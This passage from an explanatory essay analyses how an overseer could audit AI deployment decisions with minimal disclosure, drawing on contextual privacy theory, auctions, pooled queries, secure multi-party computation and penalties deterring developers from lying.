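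Anthropic had a clause like OpenAI's until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite dropped its commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause for lowering safeguards, but it ties the company's firmest promises to delay to what competitors do. (Anthropic still listed that version, 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.) The promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

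- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

Both conditions are "all must pass" rules, this time across competitors. Suppose an overseer checked whether Anthropic was in the lead by asking each competitor whether it would soon have a highly capable model. One yes would be enough to decide the question, so every no before it would have unnecessarily revealed something about a rival's research plans.

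At present, no overseer asks these questions. The companies judge their rivals themselves, mostly from outside, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a condition holds. According to Williams and colleagues, this is because a rival may exaggerate a model's performance or keep its safeguards secret, and people who observe the model's behaviour may miss precautions taken before release. Companies find even their own models hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

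An absolute standard would avoid both difficulties, since each developer's licence would depend only on its own facts. A stronger reason to be wary of comparisons, from Williams and colleagues, is that the least responsible company can end up setting the standard for everyone. Anthropic replies, in effect, that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. If that is right, a better decision justifies some surplus disclosure about a rival. But someone must be able to question the rival, and the present frameworks don't provide for that.

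### A shared limit on deployments

A regulator might also limit deployments across the industry. A fixed number of licences, handed out in queue order, passes the test, but a limit on total risk does not. Suppose the limit is 10 points and each of two developers has a model that carries 3 or 6 points. Both models fit within the limit unless both carry 6, so three of the four corners are again alike and the fourth differs. Giving one developer priority doesn't help, because both still deploy in those three cases.

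Auctions are another way to share out a limited number of permits. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists like this design because bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not what they pay, so they do best by bidding what the permit is worth to them.

Haupt and Hitzig prove that this auction fails whenever there are at least three bidders and three possible bids. Suppose one developer bids 9 and the other two bid either 4 or 6. The price is then the higher of their two bids:

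| | Third developer bids 4 | Third developer bids 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Second developer bids 4 | winner pays 4 | winner pays 6 |
| Second developer bids 6 | winner pays 6 | winner pays 6 |

If both bid 6, either could have bid 4 without changing the price, but not both. The seller must therefore learn more than it needs to about one of them. With at least nine possible bids, the auction fails even if no two bidders ever bid the same amount. Selling several permits at the highest losing bid also fails if there are at least two losers, because the same square applies to their bids.

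The problem disappears with only two bidders. The seller raises the price step by step until one drops out. The loser's bid sets the price, so it is part of the outcome, and the seller never learns how much more the winner would have paid, which a sealed-bid version would reveal. Haupt and Hitzig cite a sale of radio spectrum in New Zealand where the government drew criticism because a second-price auction had exposed how much the winner was willing to pay.

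A regulator that wants both privacy and honest bids therefore cannot get both from either auction. The first-price auction passes the test but gives bidders a reason to bid less than a permit is worth to them. The second-price auction removes that reason but fails the test.

### One developer whose facts the overseer must check

With a single developer, the overseer can always pass the test by asking one combined question, "Do you meet all the conditions?" But an overseer usually cannot check the combined answer directly. It can test the model's capability, inspect the security of the weights and see whether monitoring is running, and each of these checks establishes only one elementary fact.

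Suppose the overseer accepts only facts it can check in this way. The developer puts each fact and its evidence in a separate sealed envelope, with no envelope for the combined answer. Each fact now takes the role that a separate party had before. If the overseer opens "capability" and finds a pass, then opens "security" and finds a failure, it did not need to learn the capability result. The Corners Lemma applies unchanged, even though all the envelopes belong to one company.

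The formal test is even stricter if it treats the company as one party, because it then allows only one end node per outcome. A deploy-or-refuse rule has two outcomes, so it can use only one elementary question. A rule as simple as the exclusive-or of two facts fails, because the overseer needs four end nodes to compute it.

The loss can be large when the decision depends on many small facts. Suppose a model must solve fewer than 60 of a hundred dangerous tasks to pass, and it solves 30. An overseer that checks the results one at a time must see at least 41 failures to be sure that the model passes. None of the results it opens is pivotal, because changing any one of them would leave the total at 29 or 31. The overseer therefore learns at least 41 surplus facts about which attacks the model can and cannot carry out, when the developer could have given the answer in a single bit.

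## How many questions are needed, and who is exposed by their order

In the example of the hundred dangerous tasks, 41 failures prove that the model solved fewer than 60, whatever happened on the other 59. A set of facts that settles the outcome in this way is a *certificate*. A certificate for refusal would need 60 solved tasks.

Certificates for a yes and for a no can differ greatly in size. Under "all must pass", one failure is enough to justify a refusal, but an approval needs every fact. If a rule requires at least 8 of 10 safeguards to work, 8 working safeguards are enough for an approval, and 3 broken ones are enough for a refusal because at most 7 can then be working.

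### Finding a certificate

An overseer doesn't know in advance where to look. With ten safeguards, the first nine they check may include seven that work and two that are broken, so the decision depends on the tenth. A rule's *query complexity* is the number of questions that the best protocol needs in the worst case. For this rule it is 10, although no certificate needs more than 8 facts. For the hundred tasks it is 100. The typical case takes fewer questions. If the model solved 30 tasks and the overseer opens the results in random order, they will reach the 41st failure after about 58 results on average.

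Someone who already knew the facts could do better. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, imagine an all-knowing oracle who must prove to an uninformed outsider that an outcome is right. In the example, the oracle would show 41 failures and stop. Any protocol that finds the right outcome also gives the overseer a proof of it, so the parties must communicate at least as much as the oracle would in its shortest proof.

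A developer that wants approval can act as the oracle when pointing to eight safeguards that work, but it has no such incentive to point to three that don't. An overseer can get around this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, which may deploy only if it opens eight envelopes that show working safeguards. A developer that can't do so need not open any. The overseer then learns very little from a refusal, which protects privacy but makes it harder to get the fault repaired.

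### Decisions that need a great deal of communication

Some decisions have no short certificate. Suppose a government wants to divide 30 different blocks of computing time between two developers to maximize the total value they get from them. Each developer may value any combination of blocks differently. Nisan and Segal prove that any exchange of messages that finds the best division must also reveal *supporting prices*, at which each developer would choose exactly the blocks it receives. In general, this requires a price for every combination, and 30 blocks have more than a billion combinations (2³⁰ − 1). In the worst case, the developers must communicate at least as much as one of them would by stating all its preferences.

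The result holds even if both developers are truthful. Settling for a rough answer doesn't help much either, because guaranteeing a better outcome than selling all the blocks as a single lot still takes an exponential amount of communication. A rough answer does help if the blocks are identical, because the government can then get within any chosen percentage of the best division using a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

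*The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the analysis to goals other than the highest total value. Instead of prices, each party receives a *budget set*, a list of alternatives, and confirms that the proposed outcome is the best one on its list. Segal proves that, for a large class of social choice rules, every proof of an outcome reveals enough to construct such lists. Confirming that an outcome is the best on a longer list reveals more about a party's preferences, so Segal also shows how to find lists that prove the outcome while revealing as little as possible.

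Some problems are easy by this measure. One is *stable matching*, in which no student and school would both rather have each other than the match they got. Under a standard condition on preferences, the usual procedure finds a stable matching with exponentially less communication than full disclosure would take. Yet stable matching is among the rules for which *Contextually Private Mechanisms* proves that individual questions cause surplus disclosure, at least when there are no spare places and students hold their own test scores. The usual procedure needs little communication but still reveals unnecessary facts, because whoever runs it also learns about tentative matches that are later broken.

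These theorems don't cause a problem for the deployment example, since three yes-or-no facts never take more than three answers to establish. The theorems would matter to a regulator that had to settle many connected questions at once.

### The extra cost of selfish parties

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, ask how much more the parties must communicate if they will lie when it benefits them. Suppose one permit should go to whichever of two developers values it more, and the first developer's value is one of four amounts. If both are honest, three bits are enough. The first developer reports its value in two bits, and the second uses one bit to say which of them should have the permit.

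If the developers are selfish, no system of payments can make this protocol work. The first developer would be honest only if it faced a price close to the second developer's value, which the second never states. Fadel and Segal show that no other three-bit protocol works either, but that five bits are enough.

Fadel and Segal also prove that if honest parties need b bits and some payments can make truth-telling worthwhile, selfish parties need at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits. Each party can state in advance how it would answer at every point in the tree, which gives enough information to calculate the payments. They found a case where selfish parties need exponentially more bits than honest ones, even if honesty only has to be a party's best choice on average, given what it believes about the others. They left open whether this can also happen under the stricter requirement that honesty be best even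 for a party that knows everyone else's information. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, showed that it can by constructing a two-party rule.

Fadel and Segal describe a case with some bearing on audits, in which a manager has a goal and an expert knows which action would achieve it but has preferences of its own. In the short protocol, the manager names the goal and the expert names the action, but the expert will then name whatever action it likes best. The expert tells the truth only if it has to explain what every action does before hearing the goal, which takes exponentially longer.

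An overseer is in the manager's position if it announces a limit of 60 tasks and asks whether the model scores below it. It could keep the limit secret and ask for all the results, but the developer would then have to disclose much more. Even then, secrecy would help less than in the theory, because a developer who doesn't know the limit can still guess that low scores look safer.

### Few questions or little disclosure

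Even when all parties are honest, the protocol with the fewest questions may protect privacy poorly. Suppose an overseer wants to know which of two models has the higher safety score, from 1 to 100, and what that score is. It could repeatedly halve the range by asking each developer "Is your score above 50?", then "above 25?" or "above 75?", depending on the answer. Since 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100, seven questions are enough to find one score and 14 to find both. But the overseer then also knows the exact lower score, which it did not need.

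The descending protocol from the auction example avoids this because it reveals only the leader and its score. But if both scores are very low, it takes 198 questions, two for each score from 100 down to 2. With a million possible scores, the comparison would be 40 questions against almost two million.

*New lower bounds for privacy in communication protocols* (Kerenidis, Laurière and Xiao, 2013) describes the mirror image of this problem, in which two people want to find the smaller of their numbers. In the shortest deterministic protocol, both announce their numbers in full, while in a perfectly private one, they count up from zero until one of them says yes, the count has reached their number.

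The cryptographer Eyal Kushilevitz showed in 1989 that the number of message rounds needed to compute a function privately varies widely between functions. In his setting, two parties each hold an n-bit number and want to compute a function of both without revealing anything beyond the result. For every g from 1 to 2 × 2ⁿ, there is a function they can compute privately in g rounds but not in g − 1. With seven-bit numbers, some functions need 256 rounds, although the parties could share both numbers openly using 14 bits.

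In an audit, 198 questions may be a small burden, because a developer that has measured its score once can answer all of them from that measurement, and software can open the envelopes. If the questions had to go to people, the overseer could group scores into ten bands, which would cut the maximum to 18 questions. But the overseer would sometimes name the wrong leader when both scores fell in the same band.

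### Choosing who is exposed

Even when every protocol causes some surplus disclosure, an overseer has to pick one. The April 2024 version of *Contextually Private Mechanisms* compares protocols by listing their violations. Each violation is a pair of a party and a profile at which that party makes a surplus disclosure. One protocol is more private than another if its list is contained in the other's. A protocol is *maximally contextually private* if no other protocol for the same rule has a list strictly contained in its own.

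The deployment example has three parties and eight profiles, so a list could have at most 24 entries. An overseer that always collects all three answers produces 18. Asking the developer, the host and the provider in turn and stopping at the first no is strictly better, because it leaves 8 of those 18: six for the developer, two for the host and none for the provider.

Each of the six possible orders has a list of eight entries, and none of these lists contains another. All six protocols are maximally private, so the overseer has to choose among them on other grounds.

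The choice arises when parties are pivotal together but not alone. If the developer and the host both fail, for example, the order of the questions determines which of them is exposed. Haupt and Hitzig recommend deciding first whom to protect and in which situations, and they call this selection a *protection set*. The overseer then questions the protected parties as late as possible. By then it knows as much as it can about everyone else, and it may not need to ask them at all.

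Suppose each of the three parties has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. The developer, asked first, makes a surplus disclosure whenever at least one of the others would fail, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The host, asked second, makes one if the developer passes and the provider would fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The provider, asked last, never makes one, because the overseer asks it only when its answer decides the outcome. Drawing lots for the order would give each party a risk of about 9.3%.

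Most of this exposure occurs because the overseer doesn't know which party to ask first. A surplus disclosure is unavoidable only when at least two parties fail, according to the theorem about pivotal parties, and this happens in 2.8% of cases. In the other 16.2%, only one party fails and the overseer asks a different party first. An oracle could have prevented these disclosures by directing the overseer to the party that failed.

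An overseer with a good guess about who will fail can therefore do much better. Suppose the chances of passing are 99% for the developer, 90% for the host and 70% for the provider. If the overseer asks the developer first, then the host, then the provider, the developer makes a surplus disclosure in 37% of cases and the host in about 30%. In the reverse order, the provider makes a surplus disclosure in about 11% of cases, the host in 0.7% and the developer never. The reverse order also takes fewer questions, 2.3 on average instead of 2.9. Speed and privacy conflict here only if the overseer most wants to protect the party most likely to fail.

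Haupt and Hitzig study how to protect bidders' privacy in a second-price auction. In their *ascending-join* protocol, the seller raises the price with only two bidders active at a time, and when one drops out, the next joins at the current price. Suppose four bidders are willing to pay 4, 3, 8 and 2. The third wins and pays 4. The seller asks the fourth bidder only whether they would pay more than 4, and so never learns that their limit is 2, which an ordinary ascending auction would reveal because all bidders take part from the start.

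The ascending-join protocol protects the winner and those losers late in the queue, while a descending counterpart protects all the losers but only some winners. Neither is more private than the other. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that losers may need protection more when the same people meet repeatedly, as in Google's advertising auctions. For the US government's 2017 broadcast spectrum auction, they prioritize protecting the winners.

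In a deployment audit, the developer's capability test results are probably more sensitive than a statement that monitoring is running, which is a reason to ask the developer last, the order that protects it best. But under live questioning, the party asked last can tell that its answer decides the matter, so this order also gives the developer the clearest reason to lie.

### Measuring a partial leak

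A list of violations shows who discloses something unnecessary and when, but not how much. Suppose an overseer asks the developer whether its model solved fewer than 60 tasks, hears yes, and then finds that the host has failed. The developer has disclosed something unnecessary. If the overseer also demanded the exact score, the developer would disclose more, but the list would stay the same.

This matters because one of Haupt and Hitzig's main theorems uses it. For many rules based on scores, they show that any protocol has the same list as one that asks each party about a steadily rising or falling threshold. Their proof adds questions to the original protocol, and some of these reveal more about parties who had already disclosed too much.

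An overseer that cares about the size of a leak needs a different measure. Bar-Yehuda, Chor and colleagues (1993), in *Privacy, Additional Information, and Communication*, studied the least information that two parties must reveal about their data in order to compute a function of it. A related measure, which Kerenidis and colleagues call the external information cost, is the average amount that an observer of the messages learns about the data. For a fixed tree of questions it equals the entropy of the end nodes,

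H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability of reaching each one.

In the example where each party has a 90% chance of passing, the end nodes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729, so the formula gives 1.27 bits. The decision alone reveals 0.84 bits, and disclosing all three answers reveals 1.41. Stopping at the first no therefore removes only about a quarter of the information the decision didn't require. The remaining 0.43 bits of unneeded information come entirely from refusals, where the overseer learns which party ended the audit.

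Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2009), in *Approximate Privacy*, count profiles instead of bits. Their *privacy-approximation ratio* at a given profile is

(number of profiles with the same outcome) ÷ (number of profiles at the same end node).

A ratio of 1 means that the overseer learns only the outcome. Seven profiles lead to a refusal in the deployment example. If the developer says no, four of them are still possible and the ratio is 7/4. If only the provider fails, the overseer knows the exact profile and the ratio is 7. The table compares the two measures, with averages that use the 90% chances:

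| What the overseer learns | Average information | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 0.84 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Answers in turn, up to the first no | 1.27 bits | 1.79 | 7 |
| All three answers | 1.41 bits | 2.63 | 7 |

The averages distinguish the careful protocol from full disclosure, but the worst ratio doesn't, because under both there is a case in which the overseer ends up knowing everything. The averages depend on how likely each profile is, which an overseer may not know.

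Feigenbaum and colleagues use their ratio to show what an overseer can gain by giving up perfect privacy. In a second-price auction with two bidders and 128 possible bids, essentially only the ascending auction is perfectly private, and it can take more than 250 questions. An auction that repeatedly halves the range of possible bids takes at most 14. Its ratio averages 4.5 if all bids are equally likely, but is at least 11 in the worst case. That trade-off would be acceptable for many purposes.

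No such trade-off exists if the outcome is only the name of the higher scorer. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that when each party has 128 equally likely possible scores, every protocol has an average ratio of at least 127.5 for an outside observer. A careful protocol still helps a great deal, since disclosing both scores would give a ratio of about 8,200. The same bound applies to deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 127, as a regulator would if it capped the combined risk of two models at about that level.

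We can also measure a leak by how far it moves the overseer's beliefs. Eilat, Eliaz and Mu propose this measure in *Optimal Privacy-Constrained Mechanisms* (2019) for a seller dealing with a single buyer. If p is the seller's belief about the buyer's type before the exchange and q is its belief after, the loss of privacy is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* Σ q log(q/p). Telling the seller something it already knew causes no loss. They then ask how the seller can earn the most without exceeding a cap on this loss. In the static mechanisms they study, the best method is to ask only which of a few intervals the buyer's type falls in, much like the bands of scores above.

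Haupt and Hitzig object that measures of this kind treat all information alike. In the deployment example, for instance, the provider discloses 0.38 bits on average, not much less than the developer's 0.47, although the overseer never asks the provider anything unnecessary.

A cap on the loss could also do harm in a safety audit. If the overseer thinks a party is 90% likely to pass, a yes moves its belief by only 0.15 bits, but a no moves it by 3.3. Eilat and colleagues consider both a cap on every answer and a cap on the average. If no answer may carry more than one bit, the overseer can't ask directly about any failure it thinks is less than 50% likely, which rules out questions about most of the dangers an audit is meant to find. A cap on the average is far more lenient. An answer that reveals a failure with a 1% probability carries 6.6 bits, but the answer to that question carries only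 0.08 bits on average.

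## Pooled questions that hide who answered what

The proof of the Corners Lemma requires every question to go to a single party. Suppose the overseer could instead ask all three parties together, "Did all of you say yes?" A yes would mean "deploy" and a no would mean "refuse", so the protocol would have one end node for each outcome and would pass the test. If each party has a 90% chance of saying yes, the overseer would learn 0.84 bits on average, exactly what the decision reveals, instead of 1.27.

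This is a pooled question, which Haupt and Hitzig call a *count query*. For a set S of types, let k be the number of parties whose type is in S. The answer shows which of several ranges k falls in, without showing whose types are in S. Here S contains the types that pass, and the question is whether k = 3. Majority voting, "one is enough" and "at least 8 of 10" also depend only on a count, so one pooled question decides each of them.

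"How many of you said yes?" fails the test because (yes, no, yes) gives two and (no, no, yes) gives one, though both lead to a refusal. The exact count reveals 0.98 bits on average. In a later version of their paper, Haupt and Hitzig define count queries as exact tallies and prove that, like individual questions, they cause surplus disclosure wherever parties are pivotal together but not alone. To escape the impossibility, the overseer has to avoid learning the exact tally as well as who gave each answer.

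### Unsigned envelopes

The simplest version needs only stationery:

1. Each party writes yes or no on a slip and seals it in an unsigned envelope identical to the others.
2. The parties drop their envelopes into a box, and someone shakes it.
3. The overseer opens the envelopes one at a time and stops at the first no.
4. Three yeses mean "deploy". A no means "refuse", and the overseer destroys any unopened envelopes.

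This still leaks a little. If the overseer opens a yes and then a no, it knows that at least one party passed.

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2010), in *Perfect Implementation*, describe a method for two parties that leaks nothing beyond the outcome. For the developer and the host, a mediator seals four envelopes in public and lays them out in a square, with one row for each answer the developer could give and one column for each answer the host could give. One envelope contains "deploy" and the other three contain "refuse". The developer, in private, moves the row for its true answer to the top. The host, also in private, moves the column for its true answer to the left. The mediator then opens the top-left envelope. (The seals must be hard to copy, since each party is alone with the envelopes for a while.)

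A third party would raise the number of envelopes to eight, which is still manageable. But if two parties each held 150 bits of information, the method would need 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Izmalkov and colleagues therefore also give a general method, which encodes each bit in five envelopes and shuffles them in a machine like those used for bingo. The length of this method grows only in proportion to the size of the calculation. Lepinski and Micali (2005), in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, had already shown that ballots and a ballot box are enough to compute any function, no matter how many players collude.

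The results of the hundred dangerous tasks could also go in unlabelled envelopes. If someone shuffles the envelopes, the overseer can still stop after 41 failures, but it no longer learns which attacks the model failed to carry out. Someone would have to confirm that every envelope held a genuine result.

### Finding a price before finding the winner

The second-price auction works with pooled questions, although it fails with individual ones. Suppose again that four bidders are willing to pay 4, 3, 8 and 2. The seller asks, "Is exactly one of you willing to pay more than 1?", then asks the same about 2, 3 and 4. The answer is no until the seller asks about 4, because only the third bidder would pay more than that. The seller announces a price of 4, and the bidder willing to pay more comes forward to claim the object. The seller never learns that this bidder would have paid 8, or what the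 two lowest bids were.

Haupt and Hitzig call this a *tâtonnement* protocol, after the French economist Léon Walras's account of how markets grope towards a price. It has two phases, and they prove that any such protocol passes if it meets two conditions:

- Different endings of the first phase lead to sets of outcomes that do not overlap.
- Whatever the first phase finds, the second phase is contextually private.

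To prove this, we compare two profiles that differ in one party's type and finish at different end nodes. If the first phase separated them, their outcomes come from disjoint sets, so they differ. If the second phase did, their outcomes differ because that phase is contextually private. In the auction, each ending of the first phase fixes a different price, and the second phase only identifies the winner.

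The auction works only if the two highest bids differ. If both are 8, two bidders will pay more than 7 but nobody will pay more than 8, so the seller never finds a price at which exactly one bidder remains. Ties are more likely when bidders must choose from a few round numbers.

Haupt and Hitzig also describe a version with unsigned envelopes, one for each bidder at each price. A seller who opens every envelope at each price can work out the losing bids, but not who made them. The seller sees four bidders willing to pay more than 1, three willing to pay more than 2, two willing to pay more than 3 and one willing to pay more than 4, so the losing bids must have been 2, 3 and 4. Haupt and Hitzig write that the seller learns only that the losing bids were below the final price, which isn't quite right. Anonymity still gives bidders some protection. The Texas lawsuit alleges that Google used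 each advertiser's past bids to set a personal minimum price, which it could not do with anonymous bids.

Matching students to schools is harder. An overseer can find a stable matching by raising admission cutoffs, like prices, until no school has more takers than places. But a pooled question covers the demand for only one school at a time. If the overseer learns that the first school has enough places and then that the second does not, the first answer was unnecessary. This is the "all must pass" problem again, with schools in place of parties. Haupt and Hitzig solve it with questions that combine several counts, such as "At these cutoffs, does every school have enough places?"

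They also argue that single counts can never be enough, but their proof has a gap. In their example, two students compete for one place. The first scored 90 or 70 and the second scored 80 or 60, so the second student gets the place only by scoring 80 when the first scored 70. The proof covers only exact tallies, but the question "Did both of you score either 70 or 80?" would identify that case, and it counts as a pooled question under the definition they use for auctions.

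### Computing with random shares

*Secure multi-party computation* uses arithmetic instead of envelopes to let several parties compute a joint result from their private inputs without showing those inputs to anyone.

In the deployment example, let each party that passes choose the number 0, and each party that fails choose a random number from 0 to 999. Each party then splits its number into three random shares that add up to it, counting only the last three digits of any sum. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. Suppose that only the host fails, and that it draws 417:

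| | Share held by developer | Share held by host | Share held by provider | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's number | 312 | 905 | 783 | 0 |
| Host's number | 648 | 120 | 649 | 417 |
| Provider's number | 271 | 56 | 673 | 0 |
| Sum | 231 | 81 | 105 | 417 |

Each party adds up the shares it holds and sends the sum to the overseer, who adds the three sums and gets 417. Since this isn't 0, the overseer refuses. If all three had passed, the total would have been 0.

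The developer has seen only two numbers from the others, 648 and 271, and both are random. The overseer's total is also random whenever anybody fails, so it doesn't show who failed or how many did. A failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a total of 0, which would lead the overseer to deploy wrongly, but with 20-digit numbers the risk is negligible. The overseer must keep the total to itself, because a host that had drawn 417 and saw a total of 417 could work out that the others had almost certainly passed.

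Adding shared numbers is easy because each party can do it alone. To multiply them, the parties must exchange more messages, but with both operations they can compute practically any rule.

### The Danish sugar beet auction

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the first large practical use of the technique, a market for sugar beet contracts. Several thousand Danish farmers grew beets for Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts they could sell to one another. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move quickly to the farmers who could use them best. The solution was a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers state how much they would trade at each price, and the auctioneer finds the price at which supply meets demand.

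No single party was suitable as the auctioneer. A bid reveals a good deal about a farmer's finances, and Danisco could have used that information when it renegotiated contracts. But the auction couldn't exclude Danisco, because some of the contracts were security for debts that farmers owed it. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore ran one server each, and the farmers' software split every bid into shares for the three servers.

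The servers computed the result on 14 January 2008, using three laptops. There were 1,229 bidders and 4,000 possible prices. The servers found the right price in about 12 steps by comparing total demand with total supply at a price in the middle of the range, then halving the range each time. They could safely reveal the result of every comparison, because anyone who knows the final price can work out those results. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The auction ran every year until 2015, according to Partisia, a company that one of its designers co-founded.

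The designers assumed that the three operators would follow the rules, but any two of them could have read every bid by combining their shares. Trusting them not to do so seems reasonable when two of the operators are a monopolist and the association of its suppliers. Splitting the bids into shares also meant that no operator had to take responsibility for storing them, which none of them wanted to do.

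Haupt and Hitzig cite this auction as a case where a simpler method might have been enough, since its designers, Bogetoft and colleagues, raised that question. But the designers also explained what a simpler method would have revealed. One server could have shuffled the encrypted bids and passed them to another, which would have decrypted them without knowing whose they were. The second server would still have seen how much farmers were willing to trade at every other price, and a monopolist could profit from that information without knowing any names.

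### Trust, small groups and understanding

Pooled questions require more trust than individual ones. A party that answers an individual question knows what it has disclosed, but a party that drops its answer into a box in an envelope has to trust whoever handles the box. Izmalkov and colleagues reduce this dependence by replacing a trusted mediator, who acts in private, with a verifiable one, who acts only in public. Secure computation requires the parties to trust that not enough server operators will collude to expose the answers. An audit would therefore need operators with opposing interests, which a developer and the cloud host it pays may not have. Sealed hardware could also do the calculation, but Bogetoft and colleagues object that someone must still install and maintain the hardware that holds everyone's data.

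The verdict itself still reveals something about the parties' answers, and Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, point out that the standard security models for secure computation ignore this leak. It can be large in a small group. If the developer, host and provider have 99%, 90% and 70% chances of passing, an overseer that hears only "refuse" can be 80% sure that the provider failed. If the developer and the host both passed and tell each other so, they can be certain that the provider failed. Izmalkov and colleagues treat this loss of privacy as part of the rule itself, so no way of carrying out the rule should be expected to prevent it. That seems right, but it won't do much to reassure a party that fears exposure.

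People may also not understand the protection. According to *Comparing Information Without Leaking*, a web page about a puzzle studied by Ron Fagin, Moni Naor and Peter Winkler, cryptographic solutions do well on every criterion except simplicity. In the puzzle, two people have each heard a complaint and want to know whether both complaints came from the same person, without naming anyone. *Comparing Information Without Leaking It* describes a low-tech solution that uses a row of paper cups, one for each possible person. Each participant puts a "yes" slip in the cup for the person who complained to them and a "no" slip in every other cup. They then remove the labels, shuffle the cups and check whether any cup has two yeses.

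The beet farmers, though, took part without such a demonstration. About 80% of survey respondents said confidential bids were important to them and they were happy with the confidentiality they got. Bogetoft and colleagues doubt most of the farmers had any idea what multi-party computation was. AI companies can hire cryptographers to check a protocol, so this objection matters less in a safety audit.

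### Who has to fix the fault

A more serious problem is that a pooled refusal doesn't say who failed, so the overseer can't tell anyone to fix anything. It can't trace a false no either. A cloud host that trains a competing model could block a rival's release without anyone finding out. (A false yes is easier to trace, because after "deploy" everybody knows that all three said yes.)

The party that answered no knows that it did, so the overseer could refuse deployment, give all parties a month to fix any problem that made them answer no, and then ask the pooled question again. This works if the party at fault wants the model deployed and can fix the problem alone, but that party may still lose its anonymity. If only the host has visibly changed its systems and the verdict changes too, the other parties will infer that the host had answered no.

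If nobody makes the repair, the overseer needs a second stage to identify the party at fault. In the auction, the winner comes forward to collect a prize, but a party that failed has no such reason to come forward, so the overseer has to question the parties in turn until one says no. If the official refusal names that party, the protocol meets both of Haupt and Hitzig's conditions. But the overseer then learns the same information as if it had asked the parties in turn from the start, 1.27 bits on average, so pooling the question adds no protection. If the refusal must list every party that failed, the overseer learns all three answers.

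A pooled question helps only if the overseer rarely has to go on to identify who refused. Suppose each of three parties has a 90% chance of passing, and one that fails has an 80% chance of fixing the fault within a month. If the overseer identifies someone after every pooled refusal, it does so in 27% of audits. If it waits a month and does so only after a second refusal, that happens in about 6%. But during that month the overseer doesn't know what is wrong. That may be acceptable if the fault is that monitoring isn't running on a model nobody can use yet, but not if the fault is that the weights could be stolen.

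The impossibility for deployment rules therefore holds only if the overseer must question one party at a time. If the overseer can instead ask whether the combined facts allow deployment, any deploy-or-refuse rule passes, including one that compares rivals' safeguards or caps their total risk. But the parties must then rely on a mediator or on mathematics that few of them will have checked for themselves.

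## Getting true answers from a developer that wants to deploy

Every protocol described so far relies on truthful answers. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* mostly does not address lying, and even its 2024 version analyzes the incentives of parties questioned live in just a few of its protocols. One is the ascending-join auction, in which honesty is *obviously dominant*, which means that at every question, the bidder's worst possible outcome after answering honestly is at least as good as the best possible outcome after lying.

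That result depends on the price. A bidder who claims a permit is worth 9 to them when it is worth 4 may win it and have to pay 8. But a developer that falsely claims its model is below the capability limit gets permission to deploy and pays nothing. Sealed envelopes don't help, because the developer can seal a false yes.

If every developer that wants to deploy says yes, the answer carries no information. An overseer that thought a developer was 90% likely to pass before asking should still put the chance at 90% afterwards. Such an audit would reveal none of the developer's secrets, but it would be no help in deciding whether to deploy.

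### How large a penalty honesty requires

Suppose a developer's model is over the limit, and a false yes would be worth G to the developer. The overseer checks the answer with probability q, and a check exposes the lie with probability d. A developer that is caught loses G and pays a penalty F. An honest no earns nothing, while a lie earns on average

(1 − qd)G − qdF.

Lying therefore doesn't pay if

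F ≥ G(1 − qd)/(qd).

With q = 0.25 and d = 0.8, one lie in five is detected, and the penalty must be at least four times the gain. A release worth $100 million would need a penalty of at least $400 million.

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a heavy fine can replace frequent checks. This suits a minimal audit, because every check opens some of the developer's evidence. If the penalty were 99 times the gain, the overseer would need to expose only one lie in a hundred. If a check catches a lie with probability d = 0.8, the overseer could leave the evidence unopened in almost 99% of cases.

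Making checks rarer and fines heavier doesn't increase an honest developer's average loss from false accusations. Suppose the overseer checks with probability q, and a check catches a dishonest developer with probability d and wrongly condemns an honest one with probability a. A condemned developer loses its gain from deployment, G, and pays a fine, F. At the smallest penalty that deters lying, G + F = G/(qd), so an honest developer loses qa × G/(qd) = aG/d on average, whatever the value of q. If a is 5% and d is 80%, that is about 6% of the gain. The main limit on fines is that a company cannot pay more than it has.

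Besides the fine, F includes any customers the developer loses and any lawsuits it faces after being caught lying. Employees may also report lies, which can expose the developer without any check by the overseer. If there were a 30% chance of such a report, independent of the checks, the total chance of exposure would rise from 20% to 44%, and the necessary penalty would fall from 4G to about 1.3G. Requiring a named employee to sign the answer should help too, since that person probably gains much less from the release than the company does and risks their career by lying.

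### What current penalties could deter

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models, or about how it manages that risk. AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The ban isn't limited to published statements, so it appears to cover answers to an overseer. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

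The 2026 text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, contains the same ban. From 1 January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

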